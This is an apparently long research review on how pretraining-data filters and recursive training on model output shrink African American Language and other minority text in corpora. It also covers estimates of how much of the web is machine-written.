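Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in AAL and text about minority identities, such as discussions of LGBTQ+ people. It probably caught the discussions because of their subject, since sexual health advice or an article about an insult can contain a listed word in any variety of English. AAL text probably triggered the filter because speakers may use listed words casually.

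According to counts by Deas and colleagues, C4's blocklist kept 280,604 of the 447,032 documents labelled AAL, or 62.8%, compared with 92.4% of all documents. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a relative retention, *k*, of about 0.68, so this one step reduced AAL's share of the corpus by about a third.

That figure depends on the automatic label, which also covers a lot of text that isn't AAL. Native speakers who read a sample found AAL more often in the documents the blocklist had removed than in those it had kept, so the true *k* is probably lower. For example, if 60% of the removed documents and 40% of the kept ones were really in AAL, *k* would be 0.57.

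The blocklist also changed which features of AAL were common. Deas and colleagues detected dropped "is" and "are" more often than any other feature before the blocklist was applied, but this feature was much less prominent in the final corpus. A blocklist filters by word, not grammar, so the dropped verbs presumably appeared more often in documents that also contained listed words. Deas and colleagues suggest that such filtering could affect some AAL speakers more than others, depending on region and class.

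Counting documents understates how much text the blocklist removed. The corpus lost 8% of its documents but 21% of its tokens, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the kept ones about 430. Longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word, so a long family memoir in AAL could be removed because of one quoted word.

### Subject, length and place

Gururangan and colleagues tested their replica of GPT-3's filter on American high school newspapers, whose writers are of similar age and whose schools' locations are known. They collected 1.95 million articles, then removed pages that were mostly video or photographs, as well as sites with too few articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools.

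In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. These are average differences after controlling for the other measured features. An AAL speaker's short, personal post would therefore be at a disadvantage even if its grammar had no effect.

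The researchers also compared average scores for 968 schools and found higher scores for larger schools and for those in richer, more urban and better educated areas. Each factor's separate effect was modest. A school in an entirely urban county would score about 7 points higher than an otherwise similar school in an entirely rural one, and doubling local home values added 1 point. Together, the measured factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. The study is good evidence that the filter scores writing from some places higher than writing from others, but it did not measure dialect.

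The filter's scores had little to do with several other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had nearly the same distribution of scores. Among 12,100 essays by English learners, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter gave Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower scores than amateur fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used these pages to identify the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. They first removed the 10% of pages with the lowest scores, so a filter that ignored occupation would remove about 10% of the pages from each occupation. A classifier with GPT-3's mix of references removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate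 agents. When they kept only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, the same classifier kept 38% of the pages by news correspondents.

Lucy and colleagues expected filters to favour organisations over individuals, since organisations can pay for editing and individuals tend to write more casually. Nearly all the filters did the opposite. The Gopher rules, for instance, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Many of the organisations' pages are short, repetitive lists of products. This result is evidence against the idea that filters simply remove whatever is informal, though the study did not identify writers' race or dialect.

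Language detectors showed the clearest geographical pattern. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Differences in subject explained some of this gap, but Asian pages still scored lowest on all four detectors after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained names of people, places or products that the detectors misread.

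### Sixteen filters on AAL

Deas and colleagues tested dialect more directly by running 16 filters on equal numbers of African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English (WME) documents from RedPajama-v2. An automatic classifier had assigned each document its dialect label with at least 80% probability. When the filters' scores were put on a common scale, AAL documents scored lower on average than WME documents on 13 of the 16 filters, including an English detector and a toxicity filter.

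Several of the 16 filters share training data or methods, so their results are not independent. Documents labeled AAL this confidently often contain no AAL, at least in C4. The AAL documents were also about 35% shorter on average than the WME ones. If the length effect in student opinion pieces also holds here, length alone would lower the AAL documents' scores from a GPT-3-style filter by five or six percentage points.

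Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used only Wikipedia as their reference, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains very little AAL. The AboutMe results suggest a possible explanation. When Lucy and colleagues kept the 10% of pages that a Wikipedia classifier scored highest, they kept 21% of the pages about music and bands and 25% of those about film. Many web documents labelled AAL contain lyrics or rappers' names, so the classifiers may have scored them highly for their subject rather than their dialect. Nobody has tested this explanation, and filters that combined Wikipedia with other sources still scored AAL lower.

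In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues compared AAL in conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the filters gave the transcripts the highest scores, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Everyday speech in AAL can therefore score fairly well, but such transcripts are rare online, and Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may affect AAL's share more than filtering does. The experiment had no matching transcripts, tweets or lyrics in WME, so it can't show how much the dialect itself lowered the scores.

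### Why a strict filter removes more

The number of documents a filter removes depends on its cutoff as well as on average scores. Suppose scores for AAL and for other English follow bell curves with the same spread, but AAL's average is half a standard deviation lower. The table shows the result at four cutoffs.

| Share of all documents kept | Share of AAL kept | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
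| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 0.24 |

The same small disadvantage reduces AAL's share by 13% when the filter is lenient and by 63% when it keeps only a tenth of documents. Emami Gohari and colleagues say that the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM remove about 90% of the data.

Developers also tend to apply several filters in a row. If a language detector has a *k* of 0.95, a blocklist 0.68 and a quality classifier 0.62, and they act independently, their combined *k* is 0.40. The loss would be smaller if the filters mostly removed the same AAL documents.

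A filter's *k* also equals the dialect's share of the corpus after filtering divided by its share before. Deas and colleagues estimate that AAL makes up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which gives a *k* of roughly 0.03. On this estimate, the filter was more than 30 times as likely to keep an average document as one labelled AAL. The FineWeb figure comes from a sample, and its margin of error gives a range for *k* of about 0.026 to 0.036.

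Much of this loss could come from genre. An educational filter is meant to score a lesson on photosynthesis above song lyrics, whatever the dialect. Suppose half of web documents are articles and half are lyrics or forum posts, and a filter that ignores dialect keeps 20% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. It would keep 10.25% of all documents. If every AAL document were a lyric or a forum post, *k* would be about 0.05 even though the filter did not penalize grammar.

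Researchers would have to compare AAL and WME texts of the same genre, subject and length to isolate the effect of dialect. But whether AAL is removed for its dialect or for these other traits matters little for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, because the AAL is missing from its training data either way.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz came closer to separating style from subject. They had a large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation, not the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

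All three classifiers gave the rewritten versions higher average scores. The average from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from Nvidia's two classifiers rose more, by about 0.4. About 6% of the documents scored 2 or less on FineWeb-Edu's classifier in their original form but would have passed a cutoff of 3 after rewriting (the paper's abstract gives the share of reversed decisions as about 7%). That classifier's average score rose in each of 26 subject areas.

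Some of the bias may come from the language model that supplied the original ratings. Three human raters each scored 100 documents by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below a Llama model's. But the raters were master's students, and the researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on typical web pages could be smaller.

This experiment didn't test dialect. Rewriting can reorganise a page and remove clutter as well as change its sentences, and a clearer page may deserve a higher score. But if the rewrite also converted AAL into WME, a rejected post might pass the filter only because its dialect was gone.

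### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier usually learns from comments that people have labelled as offensive or harmless. If the labellers mistake ordinary AAL for aggression, the classifier learns the same mistake. Sap, Card and colleagues raised this problem in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Gururangan and colleagues also cite later work by Sap and others, which found that the behaviour of Perspective API, a popular hate speech detector, matched the attitudes of conservative, white and female annotators, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic.

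Deas and colleagues found the same problem in a toxicity filter they tested in 2025. The filter comes from Dolma, an open corpus, and its developers trained it on Jigsaw, a public set of labelled comments. It gave the AAL documents a lower average score than the WME ones, so it was more likely to remove them.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) examined ways to remove toxicity from a trained model, including further training on text that a classifier labels harmless and using a classifier to steer the model's choice of words. With one steering method, PPLM, perplexity on harmless tweets rose by a factor of 2.1 for those in mainstream English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

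The models also became disproportionately worse at predicting harmless tweets with features of AAL. With more detoxification, perplexity on AAL rose to as much as 400 times that on mainstream English. That ratio comes from an extreme setting, and the researchers altered finished models rather than filtering their training data. But the experiment shows that a developer can make a model worse at predicting a dialect while trying to remove only offensive language.

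### The case for filtering

Developers filter raw web text because it contains a lot of spam, duplicated notices, computer code, pornography and hate speech. Filtering also tends to improve models' test results. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on FineWeb and on their own filtered version of it. Models trained on the filtered version scored 2.73 percentage points higher on average across 11 benchmarks, and 1.75 points higher across 20. IBM was testing its own data, but other researchers have also found benefits.

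In *GAPERON* (2025), Godey, Antoun and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 50 billion tokens from a different English dataset. One dataset had no additional quality filtering, two were stricter selections by their own classifier, and the fourth was FineWeb-Edu. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and the strictest selection had the best average scores on five benchmarks.

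Godey and colleagues used a classifier meant to select clear, accurate and well-written text rather than educational text. Their final models did worse on benchmarks than comparable models, though a language model rated their writing as more fluent. The researchers also found that quality filters tend to give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. A filter could therefore raise a model's benchmark results partly by keeping test questions in the training data.

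Deas and colleagues expect common benchmarks to contain hardly any AAL, so a filter could remove all of it from the training data without lowering the scores, and developers would have little reason to notice. But strict filtering helps only up to a point. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at later tasks, and Emami Gohari and colleagues chose a milder filter because the strictest ones leave too little text for training large models.

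C4's blocklist removed some harmful material. Native AAL speakers judged a larger share of texts to be stereotyped or inappropriate in the version of C4 without the blocklist than in the final corpus. This is weak evidence, since the speakers seldom agreed on which texts were stereotyped. Many of the objectionable texts that remained contained listed words that were respelled or partly replaced with asterisks, so the blocklist could miss insults written this way while removing an AAL speaker's casual swearing.

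Some AAL speakers may not want chatbots to use their dialect. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in WME. They distinguish between a model that can understand AAL and one that writes it, and warn that collecting more AAL without the community's consent could harm privacy. These are reasons to be careful in choosing sources and deciding how a chatbot should write. But a model trained on too little AAL may misunderstand AAL speakers, even if it always replies in WME.

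## What happens when a filter acts in every generation?

A filter that acts in every generation can shrink a dialect's share of the training data more than filtering once would, because it removes dialect from each new model's output as well as from human text. The share should level off above zero if fresh human text keeps arriving, but otherwise it falls towards zero. These conclusions rest on a simple calculation and on experiments with images, artificial data and news text, none of which tested dialect.

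### A dialect in a filtered loop

Suppose a developer builds each training set by mixing fresh human text with the previous model's output and then filtering the mixture. Five quantities determine how much of a dialect remains:

- *r* is the dialect's share of human text.
- *h* is the fraction of the mixture that is fresh human text.
- *q* is the dialect's share of the previous training set.
- *b* is the fraction of that share that the model reproduces in its output.
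- *k* is the filter's relative retention of the dialect.

The dialect's share of the next training set is then *k*[*hr* + (1 − *h*)*bq*]. The first term in the brackets comes from the human text, and the second comes from the generated text.

This model is an illustration, not a forecast. Two of its values come from C4. Before the blocklist was applied, about 0.11% of C4's documents had the African American Language (AAL) label, and the blocklist's *k* was about 0.68. The other two are assumptions: half of each mixture is human text (*h* = 0.5), and each model produces AAL at 80% of its share in the training data (*b* = 0.8).

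The first model trains on filtered human text, of which AAL makes up 0.075%. The share falls to 0.058%, 0.053% and 0.052% in the next three training sets and settles at 0.051%, a little under half of AAL's share of human text. In general, the share settles at *khr*/(1 − *k*(1 − *h*)*b*).

Without a filter, AAL's share would settle at 0.092%. If the developer then filtered only the final training set, its share would fall to 0.062%. Filtering in every generation leaves about 18% less AAL than filtering once at the end. The table shows how this difference depends on the amount of fresh human text. It gives AAL's final share as a percentage of its share of human text.

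| Fresh human text in the mixture | No filter | Filter once, at the end | Filter every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| 90% | 98% | 67% | 65% |
| 50% | 83% | 57% | 47% |
| 10% | 36% | 24% | 13% |

Filtering in every generation leaves about half as much AAL as filtering once when only a tenth of the training text is human. The difference is small when nearly all of the text is human, because there is little generated text to carry earlier losses forward.

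With no fresh human text, each round multiplies the AAL share by *kb*, or 0.544, so 4.8% of the original share remains after five rounds. Without the filter, 33% would remain. If the models reproduced AAL perfectly and only the filter reduced it, 15% would remain. If the chain started with the 447,032 documents labelled AAL in C4, the expected number would drop below one after 22 rounds with the filter and after 59 without it.

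In this model, filtering and recursive training together must do more damage than either alone, because *k* and *b* are both below one, but how much more is less certain. A very strict filter does most of its harm in the first pass. If *k* is 0.03, roughly the estimate for FineWeb-Edu, one pass over human text leaves 3% of AAL's share, and repeating the process indefinitely with half fresh text leaves 1.5%.

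### Does *k* stay the same?

The calculation assumes that the filter affects AAL equally in every generation, which is probably wrong for a fixed blocklist. A model trained on C4 after blocklist filtering would seldom produce the listed words, so nearly all of its AAL would pass the same blocklist, and only the fresh human text would still lose documents. If *k* is 0.68 for human text and 1 for generated text, AAL settles at about 0.062%, the same share as if the developer had filtered once at the end.

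However, the surviving AAL would not be typical, because the blocklist left C4 short of sentences that drop "is" and "are", and the model would presumably reproduce that shortage.

A filter that keeps the best-scoring half of the documents removes text in every generation. In the earlier example, where AAL scored half a standard deviation lower on average, such a filter had a *k* of 0.62. If the next model's output had exactly the same scores as the documents that passed, the filter would have to raise its cutoff to remove half of them. Its *k* would then be 0.78, followed by 0.82 and 0.85 in later rounds. AAL would lose a smaller fraction of its share each time because the lowest-scoring AAL would already be gone. After four rounds, it would have 34% of its original share, compared with 15% if *k* had stayed at 0.62. A real model would also generate some new low-scoring text, so the true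 figure could lie between the two.

Filters may also favour model-written text, since some, such as DCLM's and IBM's, were trained partly on synthetic examples. The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz comes closest to measuring this directly, but it cannot separate a preference for model-written text from a preference for Wikipedia's style.

Such a preference would reduce the benefit of fresh human text. If a filter kept generated documents twice as often as human ones, an even mixture of the two would become two-thirds generated. AAL would then settle at 0.039% instead of 0.051%, even if *k* within each kind of text stayed at 0.68.

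The value of *b* could also change. At a low temperature, models lose a larger fraction of a form's share as the form becomes rarer, so a constant *b* of 0.8 may overestimate how much of the form survives in later generations.

### Selection towards a partial reference

In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied selection in organisations such as hospitals and banks. These organisations may train on synthetic data because privacy rules prevent them from pooling real records. Each can check synthetic records only against its own real records. A hospital that mostly treats older patients, for instance, might reject realistic records of children because its files contain nothing like them.

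In this work, collapse means that the variance of the data shrinks towards zero. Kazdan and colleagues showed that accumulating data without selection prevents collapse, but Qiao and colleagues prove that with selection, collapse can occur even when data accumulates.

The theory starts with one batch of real data that follows a bell curve, in any number of dimensions. In each generation, the model produces candidates and a verifier keeps a fixed fraction of them, those nearest to a target. The developer adds these to all the earlier data, and the next model takes its mean and variance from the combined data. The proof assumes that the verifier's score has a single peak and falls away smoothly around it, and that the model starts close enough to be drawn towards that peak. Under these conditions, the mean converges to the target and the variance falls to zero.

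A one-dimensional example shows why accumulation doesn't help. Suppose the target is the average of the data, each generation adds a batch as large as the original dataset, and the verifier keeps the 90% of candidates nearest the target. The kept points have only about 62% of the variance of the model that produced them. After the first generation, half of the data have the original variance and half have 62% of it, so the overall variance is 81% of the original. The second batch makes up a third of the data and has 62% of that reduced variance, which brings the overall variance down to 71%.

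Each new batch is a smaller share of the total data, so the decline in variance slows but never stops. After 100 generations, about 20% of the variance remains, or about 2% if the verifier keeps only the nearest half. Without selection, each batch would have the full variance of its model, and only sampling error would reduce the total.

Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance falls at least as fast as the power law 1/*t*^ψ, where *t* is the number of generations and ψ measures how much spread the selection removes. In the example with 90% kept, ψ is about 0.38. At that rate, the variance falls to about 42% of its earlier value when the number of generations increases tenfold.

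They also derive an upper limit on a model's error on real data. This limit rises as the selected data move further from the real distribution, but the error itself need not rise with it, so this theorem is weaker evidence of harm than the other two.

Qiao and colleagues ran simulations with ten-dimensional data, and the results agreed with the theory. They selected the 5% of points nearest a target set away from the true average. Larger samples slowed the loss of variance when new data replaced old and there was no selection. With selection, it made little difference whether each generation had 100 points or 500.

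They then tried other distributions, including ones with several clusters or heavier tails. After 200 generations, the spread of the accumulated data was 95% to 104% of the original without selection and 1.5% to 14% with selection.

The test that tracked a minority cluster is the closest parallel to a dialect among these tests. The table shows the smallest cluster's share after 200 generations.

| Points per generation | Accumulate | Accumulate, with selection | Replace | Replace, with selection |
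|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.9% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 21.2% | 16.9% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 500 | 24.3% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 1.2% |

Under accumulation, selection reduced the minority cluster's share by 20% to 41%. In the same three settings, the spread of the data as a whole fell by 86% to 93%. A theorem about variance is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a minority disappears.

Selection was far more destructive when new data replaced old, though not in every row. With 100 points per generation, the minority disappeared even without selection, presumably by chance.

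### Images and news summaries

Qiao and colleagues also tested selection with image generators. For each of three datasets, they trained a first generator on 50,000 real pictures. In later rounds, they generated 200,000 candidates, kept 50,000, added these to a growing pool and drew 50,000 from the pool for training. The pool no longer included the real pictures, which were split unevenly among ten parties and used only as references for judging candidates.

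In one run, the only reference was a set of aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object. The selection method, CenterMatch, kept the candidates closest to the average aeroplane. The mix of classes in the training set quickly became less varied.

With the uneven split, the results depended on the dataset. One measure was recall, the fraction of real pictures that fall within the range of the generator's output. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, recall was 0.35 with CenterMatch and 0.48 when the researchers chose candidates at random. On STL-10, another set of objects and animals, CenterMatch did slightly better than random choice, with 0.58 against 0.53. On CelebA's faces it did much better, with 0.46 against 0.28.

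On a broader measure of the difference between real and generated pictures, CenterMatch did worse than random choice on both object datasets but better on faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces share so much structure that even a biased reference preserves their basic features. Selecting pictures that resemble a partial reference can therefore reduce diversity, but does not always do so within ten rounds.

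Their text experiment used the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and English news articles with summaries. The verifier had references only from technology news. It kept the generated summaries that shared the most words with those references, and the researchers tested the retrained models on other topics. Performance dropped early and stayed below that of models trained on randomly chosen output. The researchers say that this small test is not a comprehensive benchmark. It concerns subject matter rather than dialect, since every topic was in standard news English.

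### How a web filter differs from a hospital

A hospital wants synthetic data that represent all patients, but the reference it judges them against is incomplete by accident, so records from other hospitals would improve its judgement. A web developer, by contrast, can already see the dialect that the filter removes. If the developer has chosen Wikipedia or textbooks as the standard of good writing, the filter is working as intended, and more web pages will not correct it.

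The mathematics of a single target may still apply to both accidental limits and deliberate preferences. Qiao and colleagues treat them the same way, since either can make a verifier keep whatever is closest to some ideal. But many web filters have no single ideal. The replica of GPT-3's filter adds up weights for words and phrases, so a recipe and a political essay could both score well without resembling each other. Repeated filtering might push text towards higher scores while leaving plenty of variety in subject and style.

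The theorem also assumes a verifier that keeps a fixed fraction of candidates in every round, but a blocklist or a fixed cutoff can stop removing text once a model's output is acceptable. And it assumes no fresh human text after the first round, whereas in the dialect calculation above, a constant supply of human text keeps the dialect's share above zero.

The verifier in the theory screens only generated data, but a web filter usually screens human text too. A developer could therefore add fresh human text in every generation and still lose much of the AAL in it before training.

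### When people choose the best of several outputs

People filter generated data too. Midjourney, an image-generation service, offers four pictures for each request, and users can choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains pictures chosen this way. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out how such choices affect later models.

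In their theory, every output has a reward, which represents how much people like it, and a weight equal to *e* raised to the power of that reward. When a user chooses among several outputs, the probability of picking each one is its weight divided by their total weight.

Suppose every mainstream text has a weight of 1 and every AAL text a weight of 0.68. AAL's relative retention would be 0.81 if users picked from two candidates, 0.74 if they picked from four, and 0.68 if they picked from a very large number. Choosing from more candidates makes the selection stricter, just as raising the cutoff does for a web filter.

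If each model trains only on the chosen outputs, the average weight rises every round, by an amount that depends on how much the weights still vary. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this variation eventually vanishes and that the model produces only outputs with the highest reward available at the start. They call this a form of implicit preference optimisation because it has much the same effect as training a model directly on human preferences.

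Texts that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. A dialect could therefore survive indefinitely if its best texts received the same reward as the best mainstream ones. If they received even a slightly lower reward, the dialect would eventually disappear, though slowly if the difference were small.

The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, with a classifier in place of human users. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's estimated probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, nearly all the generated pictures showed aeroplanes within ten rounds.

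A second reward, more relevant to dialect, was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the ten classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A quality filter that was less confident about unfamiliar grammar might work against a dialect in the same way, even though nobody had designed it to judge dialect.

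When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. In this version of the theory, nobody filters the real data, so every kind of text keeps at least the share that the real data supply. If half of the data are real, a dialect cannot fall below half of its original share. In the AAL calculation, the filter also acts on human text, and the corresponding minimum is *kh*, or 34%.

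Ferbach and colleagues also prove that a model's output stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the outputs users choose make up a small enough part of the training set, less than a quarter when users choose among four candidates. This guarantee does little to protect a rare dialect, because the measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages over all the text a model produces. If a dialect with a share of 0.11% vanished and everything else expanded to fill the gap, the divergence would be about 0.0011, far below the 0.92 that the theorem allows when chosen outputs make up a sixth of the training set.

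### Several models and changing tastes

These theories follow one model in isolation, but on the web a model may learn from text that other companies' models wrote. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two models that train on each other's outputs. The pair settles into a stable state if both training sets contain enough real data, although the proof assumes a simpler kind of training objective than neural networks usually have. More human curation always brings an isolated model's output closer to what its users prefer, but with two models it can have the opposite effect in the long run, because the two models' users may want different things.

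One developer's filter might affect another's model. Suppose, in the AAL calculation, that a second developer uses no filter but takes the generated half of its training data from the filtered chain that settled at 0.051%. AAL would make up about 0.076% of the second developer's training data, compared with 0.092% if the generated half came from its own unfiltered models.

People's preferences may also change as they read more generated text. In Wei, Xie and colleagues' *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users choose the outputs they prefer, and their preferences then shift towards what the retrained model produces. Without outside reference data, an output with a large enough early advantage comes to dominate completely, and the starting point determines which output that is. With enough reference data in every round, the system reaches the same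 final state from any starting point.

The share of other data needed may be large. Wei and colleagues' bound guarantees this result only when chosen outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data, though the system may be stable well above that share. The theory also suggests that *k* could fall over time. If raters saw less and less AAL in the text they judged, they might come to find it less natural and score it lower. This is an inference from the theory, not a finding about raters.

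According to Wei and colleagues, Zhao and others found that adding reference data keeps training stable even when curators have different preferences and choose inconsistently. But a stable model could still produce very little of a dialect that most curators rate poorly.

### Selection as a safeguard

Some researchers recommend selection to prevent collapse. Qiao and colleagues describe work by Feng and others in which a sufficiently accurate verifier allows models trained on synthetic data to outperform models trained only on real data. For language models, Feng's team compared generated texts with correct reference texts and kept the closest matches. This removes errors that would otherwise pass to the next generation.

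The two sets of results are compatible. In the image experiments by Qiao and colleagues, selection reduced collapse when each party's reference was a random sample of the whole dataset, but the same methods could do worse than random choice when the references were lopsided. Selection therefore helps when the verifier's reference represents the whole distribution.

In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to select generated data so that each new estimate of the data's parameters, such as the mean, moves closer to a reference estimate. They calculate the reference estimate from samples that a person or another program has labelled good. If those samples leave out a minority, the filter will steer every generation towards a distribution without it, and the distance from the reference estimate will not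 show the loss.

Their guarantee is also narrower than it appears. According to the abstract, the method prevents collapse with a constant number of samples per generation, but the theorem assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero, which the researchers justify by letting the number of samples grow. The method is designed for families of distributions such as the bell curve, which are much simpler than natural language.

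A verifier for a dialect would have to recognise genuine use, keeping "he be driving" when it describes a habit and rejecting "he be driving right now". It would also need a measure of how common the dialect should be, which checking documents one at a time cannot provide. A verifier that accepted every well-formed text in either variety would have a *k* of 1. In the AAL calculation, the dialect's share would then settle at 0.092%, still below its level in human text, because the models would continue to underproduce it.

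The verifier would have to favour AAL slightly, with a *k* of about 1.11, to hold it at 0.11%. Choosing that *k* requires an estimate of *b* and a decision about what AAL's share should be, and neither is available.

Summaries and sums are easier to verify because each can be checked against one reference answer. Success on such tasks is good evidence that selection can remove errors, but much weaker evidence that it can preserve the proportions of different ways of speaking.

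### Are small communities at greater risk?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that collapse will reach low-resource communities first and harm them most. They use "low-resource" for communities that lack money or computing power as well as those with little text online.

Part of the argument is that people need resources such as time, money and internet access to write text and put it online, whereas chatbots let almost anyone produce text easily. If generated text grows with a community's population while human text grows with its wealth, a poorer community will have less text overall, and a larger share of it will be generated. Its members may have to publish generated text to keep their language visible, although that text could damage later models.

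They also expect filters to make matters worse. Developers will need automatic detectors to keep generated text out of training sets, and these may mistake uncommon but authentic language for machine output. Wordlists can similarly affect groups that have reclaimed an insult, because filtering out the word also removes its newer, positive uses.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper offers little new evidence that they operate together. Its one experiment used GPT-2 to score sentences in several languages that share the Latin alphabet. Languages with less training data, such as Indonesian and Albanian, were harder for the model to predict than English and French. When the researchers added generated sentences, the languages' scores shifted and began to overlap. The scores for Swedish and Polish shifted most, not those for the two languages the researchers name as examples of the tail.

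Jarvis and colleagues call this result preliminary. The caption and the main text give different numbers of sentences, and a change in the scores of a mixed collection is not the same as a loss of ability across several retrained models. The languages also differ far more from English than AAL does, so a model's behaviour with Albanian may be a poor guide to how it handles habitual "be".

The paper acknowledges several objections. Models may stabilise if enough real data remain, and the most extreme failures come from small datasets. Collapse might also be a symptom of unequal access to resources, in which case the communities would fall behind even without recursive training. A multilingual model may also not drift away from a language as it would when generating text unprompted, because users usually ask for a particular language. That protection is probably weaker for a dialect, since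 people who want an answer in English seldom specify which variety.

Another objection comes from research on iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's output. The language often becomes more regular and easier to learn, so passing text through several models might remove mistakes and keep what is useful. But Jarvis and colleagues point out that such languages can also lose the ability to express fine distinctions. The difference between "he be driving" and "he driving" could disappear in this way if nothing reintroduced it.

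Their reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is more convincing than their experiment. The forecast that total collapse would take trillions of models assumes a corpus the size of the web, and a variety with only a few thousand written words is far less protected from collapse. Kölsch, the dialect of Cologne, is much closer to that case than AAL, which has many thousands of documents even in heavily filtered corpora.

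Jarvis and colleagues also say that most experiments on collapse have used theoretical models, tightly controlled datasets or well-resourced languages. The same is true of the experiments that add a filter. The tests by Qiao and colleagues and by Ferbach and colleagues counted clusters of points or classes of pictures, or measured performance on news topics, so they give no value of *b* for a dialect and do not show how *k* changes once models begin to write the dialect themselves.

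## Is the loss visible in today's models and on the web?

Parts of the loop are visible outside the laboratory. Models now write or edit a large and growing share of web pages. When models produce African American Language (AAL), they also use its grammar differently from the way its speakers do. But the models that researchers tested came out in 2024, when much less of the web was machine-written, so training on generated web pages probably explains little of the difference.

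### How much of the web is machine-written?

For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl archives of January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the latest archive contain text that a model generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022.

Other studies counted different things. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new English pages, which the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages of any age. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classified whole English-language sites from 15 pages each, and counted a site only if a model had written most of its prose with little human input.

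| Study | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages that a detector flagged | July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| He and colleagues | Sites with mostly generated prose | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

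Jarvis and colleagues also cite Spennemann's estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. That looks too high for the web as a whole, because the growth rate that Visokay and colleagues report, about 8 percentage points a year, implies a share of only about 11% at the start of 2025. The 30% figure fits newly published pages better.

The two estimates for English pages in 2026 are harder to reconcile, because both studies used Common Crawl and the Open Pangram detector. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors. If a detector flags a fraction *f* of all pages, a fraction *a* of human-written pages and a fraction *s* of generated pages, the true share of generated pages is (*f* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*). Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully generated English texts in benchmark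 tests. At that rate, and with 1% of human-written pages wrongly flagged, a flagged share of 10% corresponds to a true share of about 13%, still far below 32.8%.

Much of the remaining gap may come from how strictly each team set the detector. It flagged about 1% of pre-ChatGPT pages in the study by Bestvater and colleagues, but 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the one by Visokay and colleagues. A stricter setting misses more AI text, especially where AI only lightly edited the page, so 10% is probably too low, but neither study shows by how much. Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, close to the 35% in the table. Their figure covers only pages with a publication date. According to the Pew Research Center, which published the study, 10% to 15% of pages have one, and these are not a random subset.

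Estimates for other languages are less reliable. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 17.0% for pages with no English, but in tests their detector caught only 36% of generated non-English texts. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered.

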